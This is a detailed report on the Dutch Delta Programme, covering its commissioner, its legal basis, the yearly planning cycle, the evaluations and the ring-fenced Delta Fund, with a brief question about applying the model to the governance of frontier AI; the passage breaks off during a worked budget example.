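# The Dutch Delta Commissioner and Delta Programme as a model for long-term risk monitoring, and what could carry over to frontier AI

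## Why the Netherlands created the Delta Programme

The Delta Programme is the Dutch national plan for flood safety, fresh water and climate-proof land use. Since 1 January 2012, the law has required the government to submit it to parliament every year. The government's Delta Commissioner proposes the plan and monitors its progress, and the Delta Fund, a separate part of the national budget, pays for much of the work. Dutch governments had built dikes and barriers for generations without such an arrangement. They adopted it to prepare for floods and droughts that might be decades away, which politicians have little reason to do when they face an election at least every four years.

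### What is at risk

About 55% of the Netherlands can flood. Some 26% lies below sea level, and another 29% lies higher but can be flooded by rivers. These figures come from *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report*, in which PBL, the national environmental assessment agency, corrected its earlier statement, made in a contribution to a UN climate report, that the whole 55% lies below sea level.

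The share of the Dutch economy exposed to flooding depends on how rare a flood one considers. *Size of the economy in flood-prone areas*, by the national statistics office (CBS), combines flood maps with regional accounts. The areas within reach of the rarest floods, those expected once in 100,000 years or less often, produced 525 billion euros in 2022, or 53% of GDP. The share was 34% for floods expected once in 1,000 years and about 1% for floods expected once in ten years. These figures measure exposure, not likely loss, because the maps combine floods that would hardly ever happen together. More than half the economy depends on the defences, but almost nobody is flooded in an ordinary decade, which explains a good deal of the politics.

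Freshwater shortages are part of the same problem. River water flowing out to sea holds back the salt water. When the rivers run low, seawater moves up the river mouths. As the sea level rises, salt also moves further inland through the ground. Farms and drinking water companies then lose part of their fresh water.

The Netherlands ran short of water in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, the infrastructure ministry declared an "actual water shortage", the second of three levels (Quell, 2026, *The Netherlands is officially in a water shortage*). By the end of the month, the Rhine was carrying less than 700 cubic metres a second across the German border, a third of the normal July flow, and water authorities in the west were keeping sluice gates shut against the sea (Darroch, 2026, *More sluice gates close but no national drought measures yet*). The ministry lowered the alert in early September.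 Drinking water suppliers were still worried about salt in the IJsselmeer, the large lake that serves as the north's reservoir (Gore-Langton, 2026, *National water shortage officially over but troubles continue*).

Protection against floods and droughts also depends on the same structures. In September 2026 the current commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the programme's second six-yearly review. According to DutchNews.nl's *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), Verdaas wants new pumps to move river water out to sea as the sea level rises, and wants the IJsselmeer to hold more water for dry summers. A fuller lake helps against drought, but it puts more strain on the surrounding dikes and makes the nearby land harder to drain, so planners have to consider floods and droughts together.

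### Who manages the water

Several bodies share responsibility for Dutch water management. The table is based on *Water Governance* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a guide from the association of the water boards. The numbers are for 2017.

| Body | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management | Sets national water policy and answers to parliament for it |
| Rijkswaterstaat, the ministry's executive agency | Maintains the coastline and the dams across the estuaries; manages the large rivers and the IJsselmeer |
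| 12 provinces | Create, regulate and supervise the water boards; license the largest withdrawals of groundwater |
| 388 municipalities | Run the sewers, deal with rainwater and urban groundwater, and make local land-use plans |
| 21 water boards | Maintain most of the dikes, control regional water levels, and treat wastewater |

The water boards, the oldest of which date from the 13th century, are unusual because they manage only water (though a few also look after roads), hold their own elections and raise their own taxes. The principle is that whoever has an interest in the work pays for it and has a say in it. These taxes came to 2.7 billion euros in 2017, and no minister can move a board's dike money to schools or hospitals.

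The drawback is that more than 400 public bodies, counting provinces, municipalities and water boards, have some part in keeping the country dry. A municipality can approve houses on land that a water board must then keep from flooding, and the board's taxpayers, or the state, may have to pay for that decision long after the councillors who made it have left office.

### Policy after disasters

For most of the 20th century, large changes in Dutch flood policy came after something had gone wrong. On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes in the south-west. It killed 1,836 people and, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Delta Act*, flooded 165,000 hectares. That month, the responsible minister appointed a Delta Committee and asked it which works the stricken areas needed and whether to close off the sea inlets. According to Deltacommissie's *Working together with water*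 (2008), the report of a second such committee, the first one also introduced the practice of basing protection standards on both how probable a flood is and how much harm it would do. Parliament passed the first Delta Act in 1958, and the barriers and dams known as the Delta Works followed.

In 1995 the threat came from the rivers. The Rhine rose to 12,000 cubic metres a second, more than seventeen times its flow in the drought of July 2026. Authorities evacuated low-lying districts along the Meuse and the Waal, the main Dutch branch of the Rhine, because they feared the dikes would fail. The dikes held, but after this scare the state sped up work on the river dikes. It later began Room for the River, a programme of 34 measures that made room for high water by moving dikes back and digging out flood plains.

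Until 2009, each part of water management had its own law. Havekes and colleagues write that new laws also usually followed a "disaster", a term they use broadly to include long droughts and floods that threatened but did not happen.

The state did sometimes make large investments without a catastrophe to prompt them. In the 1860s and 1870s it paid for two major shipping canals, to Amsterdam and to Rotterdam, and accepted heavy cost overruns. The second committee attributed this to politicians being able to see the country losing trade to Hamburg and Antwerp. So Dutch governments were able to invest early when the loss from waiting was plain to them, but the loss from a flood that may come in 2080 is not plain in that way.

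### A committee without a flood

In September 2007, the cabinet appointed the second Delta Committee, chaired by former minister Cees Veerman. Veerman called the assignment unusual, since the government had asked for advice "not because a disaster has occurred, but rather to avoid it".

The committee had reasons for concern both at home and abroad. Dutch coastal standards dated from the 1960s, and the people and property behind the dikes had multiplied since then. A 2006 audit found that 24% of the flood defences failed these standards, and the auditors could not determine whether a further 32% met them. In New Orleans, Hurricane Katrina had caused more damage in 2005 than experts had estimated. They had put the potential damage at 16.8 billion dollars, but direct damage to homes, government buildings and public infrastructure alone came to 27 billion.

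The committee planned for what it considered plausible upper limits of sea level rise, which were 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and 2 to 4 metres by 2200, including subsidence. Two years earlier, the national meteorological institute had given a range of 0.35 to 0.85 metres for 2100, excluding subsidence. The committee thought the sea was unlikely to exceed its upper values and called its figures for 2200 indicative only. It used high figures so that later generations would not be left with infrastructure too small for a bad outcome. Its report also cited a scenario in which the Rhine's average summer flow drops from 1,700 to 700 cubic metres a second by 2100. The July 2026 reading was below 700, but it was a low point in one dry summer, not an average, so it does not confirm the scenario.

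Eleven of the twelve recommendations dealt with land and water. The main ones were to:

- raise the level of flood protection in all diked areas by a factor of ten before 2050;
- decide on building in low-lying areas by weighing costs and benefits, and charge the costs to those who gain;
- keep the coast in place by adding sand, more or less of it depending on how fast the sea rises;
- prepare the Rhine for a peak of 18,000 cubic metres a second, where the existing design assumed 16,000;
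- let the level of the IJsselmeer rise by up to 1.5 metres, as a reserve of fresh water.

The committee put the cost at 1.2 to 1.6 billion euros a year until 2050, on top of existing budgets.

In its twelfth recommendation, the committee proposed a ministerial steering committee under the prime minister, a "Delta Director" to keep the work coherent and on schedule, a fund separate from the rest of the budget, and a new act to give these arrangements a legal basis. It also suggested that parliament form a permanent committee on the subject.

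### The problem the design had to solve

The Deltacommissie argued that the Netherlands, despite its record, needed new institutions to keep building dikes because its usual way of making decisions suited problems in which a disaster creates the will to act. Without a disaster, the public took flood protection for granted and did not regard it as urgent.

The timing of costs and benefits made this worse. A dike costs money while it is being built, but the flood it prevents may lie far in the future. Meanwhile, it competes for funding with projects whose results people can see soon. If a cabinet pays in 2012 for a measure to meet the conditions of 2050, about nine regular elections will take place in between. Planning horizons also differed. The committee wrote that water safety requires looking 50 to 100 years ahead, while land-use decisions often consider only the next 10 to 25 years.

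The committee also saw a risk that, with so many authorities involved, "no one ultimately accepts final responsibility". Spreading the work over time adds to this risk, because the minister who postpones a reinforcement will almost certainly be out of office when the delay matters, as will the officials who advised it. Longer-term funding alone would not have solved this, so the committee also wanted an official whose only job was the programme.

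### From advice to law

The cabinet adopted the recommendations, according to the Delta Programme's official website. In its *National Water Plan* for 2009–2015, the government records that it appointed the proposed director, by then called the Delta Commissioner, in 2009, while the Delta Act was still a draft. The first yearly programme went to parliament in September 2010.

The House of Representatives adopted the Delta Act unanimously on 28 June 2011. The first commissioner, Wim Kuijken, was already at work, so members had seen the arrangement in operation before they voted on it. The new costs, however, were still years away. According to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*, until 2020 the fund would receive money that the government had already reserved for water, and only from 2020 did the cabinet promise at least 1 billion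 euros a year. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that the parties agreed on the aim, but weaker evidence that they would keep agreeing when the programme had to compete for new money.

The act dates from 1 December 2011 and took effect a month later. It is ordinary legislation, with its provisions in the Water Act, so a later parliament can change the arrangement by a simple majority. The Centre for Public Impact is mistaken in writing that the act placed the programme in the constitution.

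The design has four parts:

- The Delta Commissioner proposes the programme, watches whether the authorities carry it out, and advises the cabinet.
- The yearly programme sets out the planned measures and the progress on earlier ones, and reaches parliament in September together with the national budget.
- The Delta Fund sets money aside for flood safety and fresh water.
- Adaptive planning means that the authorities take measures in steps, and keep checking the sea, the rivers and new research to decide whether the next step must come sooner, later or in another form.

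The last of these follows from the committee's uncertainty about sea level rise. Estimates for 2100 ran from 35 centimetres to 1.3 metres, so a fixed plan would have been either far too expensive or far too weak. The committee concluded that policy had to become adaptive.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents some of the same difficulties. Precautions take money and time now, while the harm they are meant to prevent may come later or not at all, and the officials who decide today may be gone by then. But the Dutch have had decades to monitor the sea, and public bodies own both the dikes and the gauges. New AI models arrive within months of each other, and the few private companies that build them hold most of the information about them and most of the means to act on it. Could a commissioner, a yearly plan, a protected fund and a system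 of agreed warning signs be useful under those conditions?

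## The Delta Commissioner and the yearly programme

The Delta Commissioner is a government commissioner, an official whom the cabinet appoints for a single task that involves several ministries and levels of government. The commissioner makes a proposal each year, and the cabinet must tell parliament what it did with it. The commissioner cannot approve a dike, pay for one from the Delta Fund or give orders to a water board, and so has to get others to act. Much of the Delta Act creates opportunities to do so.

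### The commissioner in law

The Delta Act added five articles about the commissioner to the Water Act. The table summarises them, based on the Delta Programme's *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011), an unofficial English translation.

| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 3.6a | The commissioner works under the direct responsibility of the minister. The government appoints the commissioner by royal decree, with the agreement of the council of ministers, for at most seven years, and may reappoint once. It may also suspend or dismiss by royal decree. |
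| 3.6b | The commissioner proposes the programme to the council of ministers each year, promotes consultation with authorities, companies and civil organisations, guards the progress of the work, and reports to the council and advises it on that progress. |
| 3.6c | Ministers must give the commissioner, on request, all the information that the programme requires. |
| 3.6d | The commissioner regularly meets provinces, water boards and municipalities, and discusses at least the progress made and the measures proposed. |
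| 3.6e | The commissioner may hold no other post, public or private, in water management, nature, the environment or spatial quality. |

The post is older than the Act. A state secretary created it by decree on 28 January 2010 (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, *Besluit betreffende de instelling van de deltacommissaris*, 2010), and Wim Kuijken started work four days later. (The *National Water Plan* gives 2009, which is when the House of Representatives asked for the appointment.) The Act made the post harder to abolish, because a cabinet can withdraw its own decree but needs parliament to repeal an article of the Water Act. *Op Peil*, the official evaluation of the Act (Veld, van Vliet-Kuiper and colleagues, 2016), describes the Delta Commissioner as the first government commissioner with a basis in statute, and at that time still the only one.

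An MP, Van Veldhoven (2011), proposed the seven-year limit in *Amendement van het lid Van Veldhoven* eight days before the House voted on the bill, and its wording entered the Act unchanged. In another amendment that day, Van Veldhoven tried to remove the condition that the council of ministers agree to the appointment, and to add a step the minister would have to take before appointing anyone. Neither change is in the Act, so the cabinet kept control over who gets the job.

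The cabinet also controls dismissal. In the official Dutch text in the Staatsblad (2011), the law gazette, the clause on suspension and dismissal is one sentence and lists no grounds. The minister may set further rules by ministerial regulation. The commissioner is therefore expected to serve the maximum term of seven years but is not guaranteed it.

The commissioner has a strong legal right to information, but only from ministers. Provinces, municipalities, water boards and companies have no such duty to provide it, so the commissioner learns what they know through the regular meetings or because they choose to share it. This is a small handicap in flood policy, because the bodies concerned are public and want the programme's money. The ban on other posts prevents a commissioner from advising on the work of an organisation that also pays him. The ban ends with the appointment, and the Act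 sets no waiting period.

The Environment and Planning Act, which has combined most Dutch law on land use and the environment since January 2024, might have changed these provisions. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Evaluatie Deltawet waterveiligheid en zoetwatervoorziening* (2016), the minister wrote that she expected the Water Act's articles on the programme to move into the new act one day, but in August 2025 they were still in the Water Act. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL* (2025), an internal note from officials to the minister, cites article 4.10 of the Water Act as the basis for submitting the programme, and the same act for the cabinet's duty to answer the commissioner. The note is good evidence that the arrangement survived the reform, but the officials had no need to cite articles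 3.6a to 3.6e, and it does not settle whether every clause about the commissioner kept its 2011 wording.

### How independent is the commissioner?

The infrastructure ministry calls the commissioner the "independent government commissioner" on the home page of the programme's website, Deltaprogramma (2026). This is hard to defend as a description of the commissioner's legal position, because the minister answers to parliament for what the commissioner does, and the cabinet chooses the commissioner and can dismiss him. The minister also manages the Delta Fund, which pays for the commissioner's office.

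The word makes more sense as a description of the commissioner's freedom to disagree in public. Verdaas, the current commissioner, used that freedom on 7 September 2026, when he handed the six-yearly review to the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans. He presented the conclusion that continuing on the present course was "no option", according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). On the same day, he said that spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing must rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over 11 billion euros a year, to at least 2%, DutchNews.nl reported. The cabinet was due to present its budget eight days later. An ordinary civil servant could hardly have made that demand in public. The ministry published the conclusion about the present course on a website it runs.

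But no article protects this freedom. The Act obliges the commissioner to advise the council of ministers and does not mention addressing the public. A critical commissioner relies mostly on the embarrassment a dismissal would cause and on the tolerance that successive ministers have shown. That may be enough protection where the parties agree on the aim, but it would be weaker under a cabinet hostile to the programme itself.

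### Influence without formal powers

The commissioner has a statutory route to the whole cabinet, because his yearly proposal goes to the council of ministers, but in practice that route passes through one ministry. Verdaas addressed his proposal for the 2025 programme to Barry Madlener, then the infrastructure minister (Deltacommissaris, *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2025*, 2024). A year later, officials at the same ministry drafted the cabinet's reply to him. The minister responsible for the commissioner therefore also has the first say in how the cabinet responds to his advice. The advantage is that the reply comes from people who know the subject and will have to carry out whatever they promise. However, it also means that nobody outside the ministry would normally write a refusal or a concession.

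Convening other authorities is probably the more important source of influence. The commissioner chairs the national steering group of the Delta Programme. As Veld and colleagues describe it, each regional or thematic steering group sends a representative there, and the commissioner's staff links the national and regional work. These authorities agree on much of the programme before the cabinet sees it. When the cabinet presented the 2026 edition, it told parliament that the programme had broad support from everyone involved. If the cabinet rejected such a proposal, it would be in conflict with provinces, municipalities and water boards at once. A drawback may be that measures to which one of the parties strongly objects never get into the proposal, and outsiders cannot easily find out what they were.

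The length of the appointment also helps. As commissioner, Verdaas dealt with three ministers in three successive years. He presented the 2025 programme to Madlener, Robert Tieman signed the cabinet's answer to the 2026 programme, and Karremans received the review in 2026. Each minister had to learn the subject, and Verdaas was one of the people who already knew it.

The first year is an even clearer example, because the work continued through a cabinet crisis that delayed the Delta bill. The cabinet that had appointed Kuijken fell on 20 February 2010, less than three weeks after he began. The House put the bill on hold as too controversial for a caretaker government, and a new cabinet took office only on 15 October. By then Kuijken had built up a staff and an organisation with the regional authorities, and delivered the first yearly programme in September.

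### What the programme must contain

Article 4.9 of the Water Act requires the programme to contain the measures of national importance against floods and water shortages, including work on water quality where it is part of the same task. The programme may also include ambitions in other fields, such as nature, as long as they do not compromise the main tasks. The House insisted on this order of priority when it amended the bill, because it did not want the money for dikes to be spent on other things.

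The article also requires the programme to cover the next 18 years, which is longer than four full parliamentary terms. For the first six years, the programme must show year by year, and in as much detail as possible, which measures the authorities will carry out and what money is available for them, with construction separated from maintenance. For the remaining twelve, it gives only an outline of the measures or kinds of measures the planners expect and the money available if policy stays the same.

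The difference in detail is sensible because a water board that will rebuild a dike in three years needs to know its budget, while a design for a dike in fifteen years might rest on outdated sea-level estimates by the time work starts. The yearly revision moves the six-year window forward, so a measure in the outline gradually becomes a project with a date and a price. Anyone who compares successive editions can see whether a measure has slipped. A new cabinet can still change the plan, since the Act requires these indications only "as far as possible" and does not bind anyone to the measures listed, but the cabinet must make the change in a document that parliament receives.

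The programme also reports on its progress. The summary of the 2026 edition, *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, puts progress towards a basic level of flood protection for everyone by 2050 at 82%. Progress on fresh water and on climate-resilient land use is only about 10% each, with a large margin of uncertainty, and the summary reports that many freshwater measures have been delayed. These figures are coarse and self-assessed, but they show that work on dikes is far ahead of the rest, an imbalance that an office trying to look successful would not choose to display prominently.

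### One yearly cycle

The cycle starts in the regions, where authorities discuss progress and new measures, and in the national steering group. Civil organisations are consulted in spring. According to correspondence about the 2024 edition, the programme's staff explained the draft on 12 April 2023 to the OFL, a consultative forum on the physical environment. The forum's chair presented the outline of its advice to the steering group on 20 April, and the formal advice followed on 4 May. The commissioner replied that the advice had affected the text in several places (Deltacommissaris, 2023). The law gives the forum this advisory role, so the consultation does not depend on the commissioner's goodwill.

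The cabinet stage is quick. For the 2026 edition, the ministry's internal note gives the dates:

- On 17 June 2025, a committee of senior officials from the ministries considered a draft of the programme.
- On 19 August, the same committee discussed the draft of the cabinet's answer to the commissioner's advice. Eight other ministries took part in preparing it.
- On 21 August, officials asked the infrastructure minister to approve the draft answer within five days.
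- On 2 September, the programme and the answer were on the agenda of a committee of ministers.
- On 16 September, budget day, the minister sent both to parliament.

In the note of 21 August, officials already told the minister that the cabinet's answer was, in essence, to endorse the recommendations. Ministers could still have changed the answer in September, but by then civil servants had agreed on it among themselves. Most cabinet business works this way, so the commissioner's contacts with officials during the spring and summer can matter as much as the formal advice.

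Article 4.10 ties the programme to the Delta Fund's budget, so members of both houses receive the planned measures and the funding details at the same time. In the 2026 edition, Deltaprogramma (2025), the cabinet's answer comes directly after the table of contents, and a later chapter gives the commissioner's own conclusion about whether the financing is secure. He judged the fund too small, and the government submitted that judgement to parliament as part of the programme.

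Parliament then questions the minister about the programme. The House's infrastructure committee sent written questions about the 2026 programme in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen* (2025), and the minister replied on 23 January 2026. The Tweede Kamer's report of a later debate with the minister shows that his reply was among the papers for it. After such a debate, article 4.10 requires the minister to inform both houses in writing of the conclusions he draws for carrying out the programme. Those conclusions then count as part of the programme, so members can change the plan during the year without amending the law. But the minister writes the conclusions, so members have to check whether he draws the ones they wanted.

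The cycle for the 2027 edition had reached this parliamentary stage by late November 2026. Nieuwe Oogst, a farming publication, reported in *Kamer bezorgd over bezuiniging op zoet water* (2026) that members worried about a cut to the freshwater programme during a debate on water on 23 November. Members also filed motions under the Delta Fund's budget. Four concerned another minister's field, and the infrastructure minister asked members to hold these back until his colleague could respond. His colleague responded a week later in a letter to the House, *Appreciaties van moties ingediend tijdens het wetgevingsoverleg Water van 24 november 2026* (2026). Some of what members want in the yearly water debate therefore lies outside the water minister's powers, and even further outside those of the commissioner who works under him.

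### A recommendation and the cabinet's answer

Article 4.9 requires the programme to show how the government took account of the commissioner's proposal and advice. The government may reject either without giving reasons for each refusal, and the Act sets no deadline for carrying out what the cabinet accepts.

In his main recommendation with the 2026 programme, for example, Verdaas wrote that it was becoming clear what the country had to do to cope with the changing climate, and that the open question was how to organise and finance it. Saying that time was short, he asked the government to start a joint review of how to pay for the work in the long term, how to cooperate across sectors, and which businesses and other parties could contribute.

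In its reply, *Kabinetsreactie op Deltaprogramma 2026* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025), the cabinet agreed that the tasks would grow, that this would have financial consequences and that pressure on the Delta Fund would increase. It promised to start the review together with the commissioner's steering group, and to propose a design for it "in the short term". The review would cover both the replacement of ageing structures and new investments for climate change, and would consider water alongside housing, energy and farming.

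The cabinet's answer was somewhat more cautious in scope than the recommendation, although it reads at first like full acceptance and the ministry's own officials summarised it that way. Verdaas had asked how the country would finance the work. The cabinet agreed to study how the costs would develop and whether the work was feasible, which is a step before deciding who pays. It would also examine "whether and in what way" to strengthen cooperation with other parties. Neither the recommendation nor the answer included a promise of money.

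It was then up to parliament to follow up. The committee's first question was when the House could expect the review. In his answers of January 2026, *Vragen bij de kabinetsreactie op het Deltaprogramma 2026*, the minister replied that preparing the assignment and the timetable required care, and that he could give dates once this was done. Four months after accepting the recommendation, the cabinet therefore could not say when the review would begin. The duty to respond had not led to quick action, but it had produced a published commitment, without which the committee would have had nothing so specific to ask about.

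Verdaas raised concerns about funding in three successive years of advice. With the 2025 programme, he asked for attention to its long-term financial security, according to the cabinet's written reply by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. The next year he wanted a formal review of financing, and by September 2026 he was calling for spending to at least double. That October, an MP asked about moving 567 million euros from a programme for the large waters to repairs of concrete structures. Minister Karremans replied that upkeep had needed considerably more money for years (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*, 2026). In early November, Verdaas told MPs that it should not be necessary to lobby for the billions that future waterworks will require, according to a newspaper extract on Drimble (*Deltacommissaris laakt lobbyen voor budget grote waterwerken*,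 2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is failure. Cabinets often take several years to accept a large new expense, and repeating the advice may be how the commissioner prepares them for it. But the sequence does show that the legal duty doesn't prevent a cabinet from endorsing advice every September while postponing the expensive part.

### Three commissioners

Kuijken served from 2010 until the end of 2018. The government reappointed him in 2017 for another seven years, but Peter Glas succeeded him in January 2019, according to the Delta Programme. Verdaas followed on 1 December 2023, according to Klimaatadaptatie Nederland's *Deltaprogramma 2025*. Glas left before the end of his first term, and neither former commissioner served the maximum of two terms, or 14 years, though both stayed longer than a full parliamentary term.

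Their circumstances explain some of the differences between Kuijken and Glas. Kuijken had to set up an organisation and reach agreement on the main choices. This led in 2014 to regional strategies and five national "delta decisions", on subjects such as protection standards and fresh water. The cabinet adopted the decisions. Glas inherited them and had to deal with the obstacles to carrying them out.

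Glas also gave advice outside the yearly cycle. Deltaprogramma's *Overzicht adviezen en vragen deltacommissaris 2019 tot en met 2023* (2023) lists letters on the consequences for the programme of a court ruling on nitrogen, on regional contributions to freshwater measures, and, in September and December 2021, on housing and climate adaptation. The housing letters went well beyond dikes and pumps to address the old conflict between municipal building plans and the work of the water boards. At least once, Glas instead gave a joint message with the minister and the association of water boards, about the first national assessment of flood defences.

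Verdaas has put a figure on the total spending he considers necessary and has criticised the way water projects compete for money. This looks like a more confrontational use of the office, but it may equally reflect the timing, because the six-yearly review gave him new evidence when costs were rising. Without a comparable list of Kuijken's letters, it is also unclear whether Glas was the first to advise between the yearly programmes. The same few articles have clearly left room for a commissioner to work mainly as an organiser, as an adviser on neighbouring policies or as a public critic of the budget.

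### What the evaluations found

The Delta Act required an evaluation within five years. Veld and colleagues delivered it in June 2016 and concluded that the Act and the resulting system of programme, fund and commissioner had worked very well. They found broad support for both the office of commissioner and Kuijken personally. They also judged that the new flood protection standards would not have come about without the Delta Programme.

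They found that the legal basis had clearly contributed to the success, because it gave the participants continuity in the short term and more financial certainty in the long term. But they considered the way of working even more important. National and regional authorities had cooperated as equals under the commissioner's direction, and had established the facts together before negotiating about measures. Smaller authorities with little expertise in water could take part because the others shared their knowledge. If they are right, copying only the articles of the Act would leave out the more important cause of the success.

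The fixed deadline each September did more to produce a plan than to get it built. The evaluators credited its "compelling rhythm" with bringing the participants to decisions by 2014. But under time pressure the participants had postponed part of the detailed work in every sub-programme, so the decisions were not quite finished and construction could not start at once. Responsibility then shifted to the regions just as they were reducing their project organisations, and the programme lost some of its energy.

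The evaluators also warned that the close network of water professionals driving the programme forward, which they called the "delta community", had to take care not to become complacent and inward-looking. This warning bears on the evaluation too, because much of its evidence came from interviews and round tables with key participants in the programme, who had reasons to think well of it. The minister called the evaluation committee independent, but it worked under the auspices of a civil service consultancy whose consultants the council of ministers appoints, and it discussed a draft of its final report with the minister. The findings may still be right, but they are closer to a well-informed insider's view than to an external audit.

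Veld and colleagues wrote that a classic evaluation of effects was not really possible by 2016, because the results of long-term water policy only appear over decades. They looked instead at whether the plans, the cooperation and the first results created the right conditions. They thought it was too early to judge whether the programme would adapt when circumstances changed.

The evaluators saw no need to amend the Act at that time. They did suggest that the cabinet consider giving climate-resilient land use a firmer legal basis in article 4.9. The minister declined to do so for the time being, and in December 2016 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu repeated that there was no reason to change the law.

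They also advised regular independent evaluations, because the Act required only one of the system as a whole. The minister sent the other evaluation required by the Act to parliament in 2021 with the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verslag evaluatie artikel III Deltawet* (2021). It dealt with an experimental article on combining water funding with funding for nature and the environment. The required evaluation of the commissioner's office therefore covers only Kuijken's first six years, when the main task was to agree on a plan and the largest expenses were still to come.

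## The Delta Fund

The Delta Fund is "ring-fenced", meaning that the government may spend it only on flood safety, fresh water, and the data and research these require. This rule protects money already in the fund, but the cabinet proposes and parliament approves how much goes in every year, so a cabinet that wants to spend less on water can propose a smaller contribution.

### What the law protects

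Articles 7.22a to 7.22d of the Water Act govern the fund. In the Delta Programme's translation, Article 7.22a limits the fund's purpose to measures against floods and freshwater shortages, and the data and studies needed for those measures. Under Article 7.22d, the fund may pay to build, improve, run and maintain the state's own water infrastructure. It may pay for cleaner water or healthier ecosystems only where they are part of the flood or freshwater task. The minister can also give subsidies from the fund and spend money on parts of the basins of the Ems, Meuse, Rhine and Scheldt, which the Netherlands shares with other countries. A final clause allows "other expenses" that serve the fund's goals, so the limits on spending are not exact.

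The inclusion of data and research matters more than the sums involved. A river gauge or a sea-level study protects nobody by itself, so it would be easy to cut from a ministry's general budget. Because the Act makes data collection one of the fund's purposes, monitoring has a legal claim on the same money as the dikes. However, the Act reserves no share for monitoring, so it must compete with the dikes for funding. The fund must also pay for the commissioner's staff and accommodation, so they do not depend on the ministry's ordinary running budget, but the Act sets no minimum for them.

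Article 7.22b puts the minister in charge of the fund. Article 7.22c lists the fund's sources of income but no amounts. The sources are a contribution from the infrastructure ministry's budget, contributions from other national budgets, payments by third parties, and any other income connected with the fund's goals. The cabinet promised at least 1 billion euros a year from 2020, but this never became a legal minimum.

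In practice, most of the fund's income comes from the ministry. The fund's 2025 accounts, which the minister submitted to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), show receipts of 1,783 million euros, of which the ministry contributed 1,580 million, or 89%. Most of the rest, about 175 million, was recorded under flood-safety investment.

The constitution requires an act of parliament for the national budget, so parliament votes on the fund every year. Parliament approved the 2026 budget late. Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Begroting Deltafonds 2026* (2026) records that the House adopted it on 24 March with 14 groups in favour, from GroenLinks-PvdA on the left to the PVV on the far right. The act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat* (2026), is dated 8 April, more than a quarter of the way through the year it covers. The next day, the House's infrastructure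 committee sent ministers its questions about a bill to change the budget.

Parties that agree on little else voted for the same water budget. Their shared support is probably a stronger safeguard than anything in the article on income, although the vote covers only one year.

Parliament has also made it harder to move money unnoticed. Since a motion by the MPs Van Helvert and Van Veldhoven in the 2015–2016 session, the ministry has had to explain changes above 5 million euros in budget articles over 1 billion euros. The rule covers the Delta Fund and the Mobility Fund, which pays for much of the country's transport infrastructure. The 2026 budget documents also include a table of changes since the previous budget for every year of the Delta Fund's planning period. A cabinet can still take money out, but MPs can see when it does and from which years.

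### How large the fund is

The fund spent 1,943 million euros in 2025, according to that year's accounts at the Tweede Kamer. An older page on the Delta Programme's website gives an average of more than 1.25 billion euros a year until 2037. The fund has clearly grown in cash terms, but comparing the two figures overstates the growth, because prices have risen since the older estimate and 2025 was a busy year, with spending 320 million euros higher than in 2024.

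The older page also reports that over 55% of the fund goes to investment and almost 45% to regular management, maintenance and overheads. The 2026 budget suggests that investment's share has since fallen. It allotted 613 million euros to investment in flood safety and 58 million to investment in fresh water, together about a third of what the fund spent in 2025. This comparison is loose because it sets one year's budget against another year's spending and omits investment in water quality, but a fall would be unsurprising when so many structures are reaching the end of their lives. The budget for flood-safety investment is also more than ten times that for fresh water, which fits the programme's much slower progress on fresh water.

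Parliament's amending act of 8 July, Staatsblad's *Wijziging begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2026), raised flood-safety investment for the year by 24.8 million euros. It also raised expected receipts under the same heading by 24.3 million, so the ministry's contribution had to cover little of the increase. The act raised the limit on flood-safety commitments by 320 million, to about 1.25 billion. Commitments are the contracts and promises that the minister may enter into during the year even if the bills arrive later. The new limit is roughly twice what the fund could pay out for flood-safety investment in 2026, and later budgets will have to cover the difference.

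### A planning period that moves forward

A dike can take more than ten years from first study to completion, and few water boards would start one if they knew only the next year's funding. The fund's budget therefore shows planned amounts for well over a decade, and the cabinet extends it by one year annually. The older page gives 2037 as the final year, and the 2025 budget sent to the Tweede Kamer ran to 2038. At that pace, the 2027 budget would reach 2040.

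The 2025 budget covered fourteen years, from 2025 to 2038. If the cabinet keeps extending the period by a year every year, the 2035 budget will also cover fourteen years. If it stopped and 2038 remained the final year, the 2035 budget would cover only four, and a water board that began preparing a dike that year would probably find no money planned for its construction.

Each extension also raises the fund's total, even if no single year's budget grows. At the older average of 1.25 billion euros a year, moving the final year from 2037 to 2038 adds about 1.25 billion. Politicians who announce totals, and journalists who report them, can easily mistake this for an increase in annual funding.

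None of the four articles requires the extension. It is a budgetary practice that a cabinet could end without amending the Water Act. The programme must look 18 years ahead, but the fund's planning period is shorter, so no published budget covers roughly the last four years of the programme.

The long period lets the cabinet set money aside before anyone knows what a project will cost. By June 2025 it had reserved 685 million euros in the Delta Fund, and another 100 million in the Mobility Fund, for a second Room for the River programme along the Rhine and the Meuse. The government told the Tweede Kamer that this was enough for a meaningful first step and that further work would show how much the programme would eventually need. Planners could start on that basis, but any later budget can change a reservation for the 2030s.

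### When a dike is two years late

Large water projects often fall behind schedule because of permits, objections or a shortage of contractors. Article 7.22c deals with this by adding any money left at the end of one year to the fund's budget for the next.

Suppose a dike costing 100 million euros is due to be built in 2027, and the fund's other work costs 900 million a year. The ministry therefore contributes 1,000 million for 2027. A permit dispute then delays the dike until 2029. The amounts below are in millions of euros.

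| Year | Contribution | Other work | Dike | Balance carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 2028 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 2029 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

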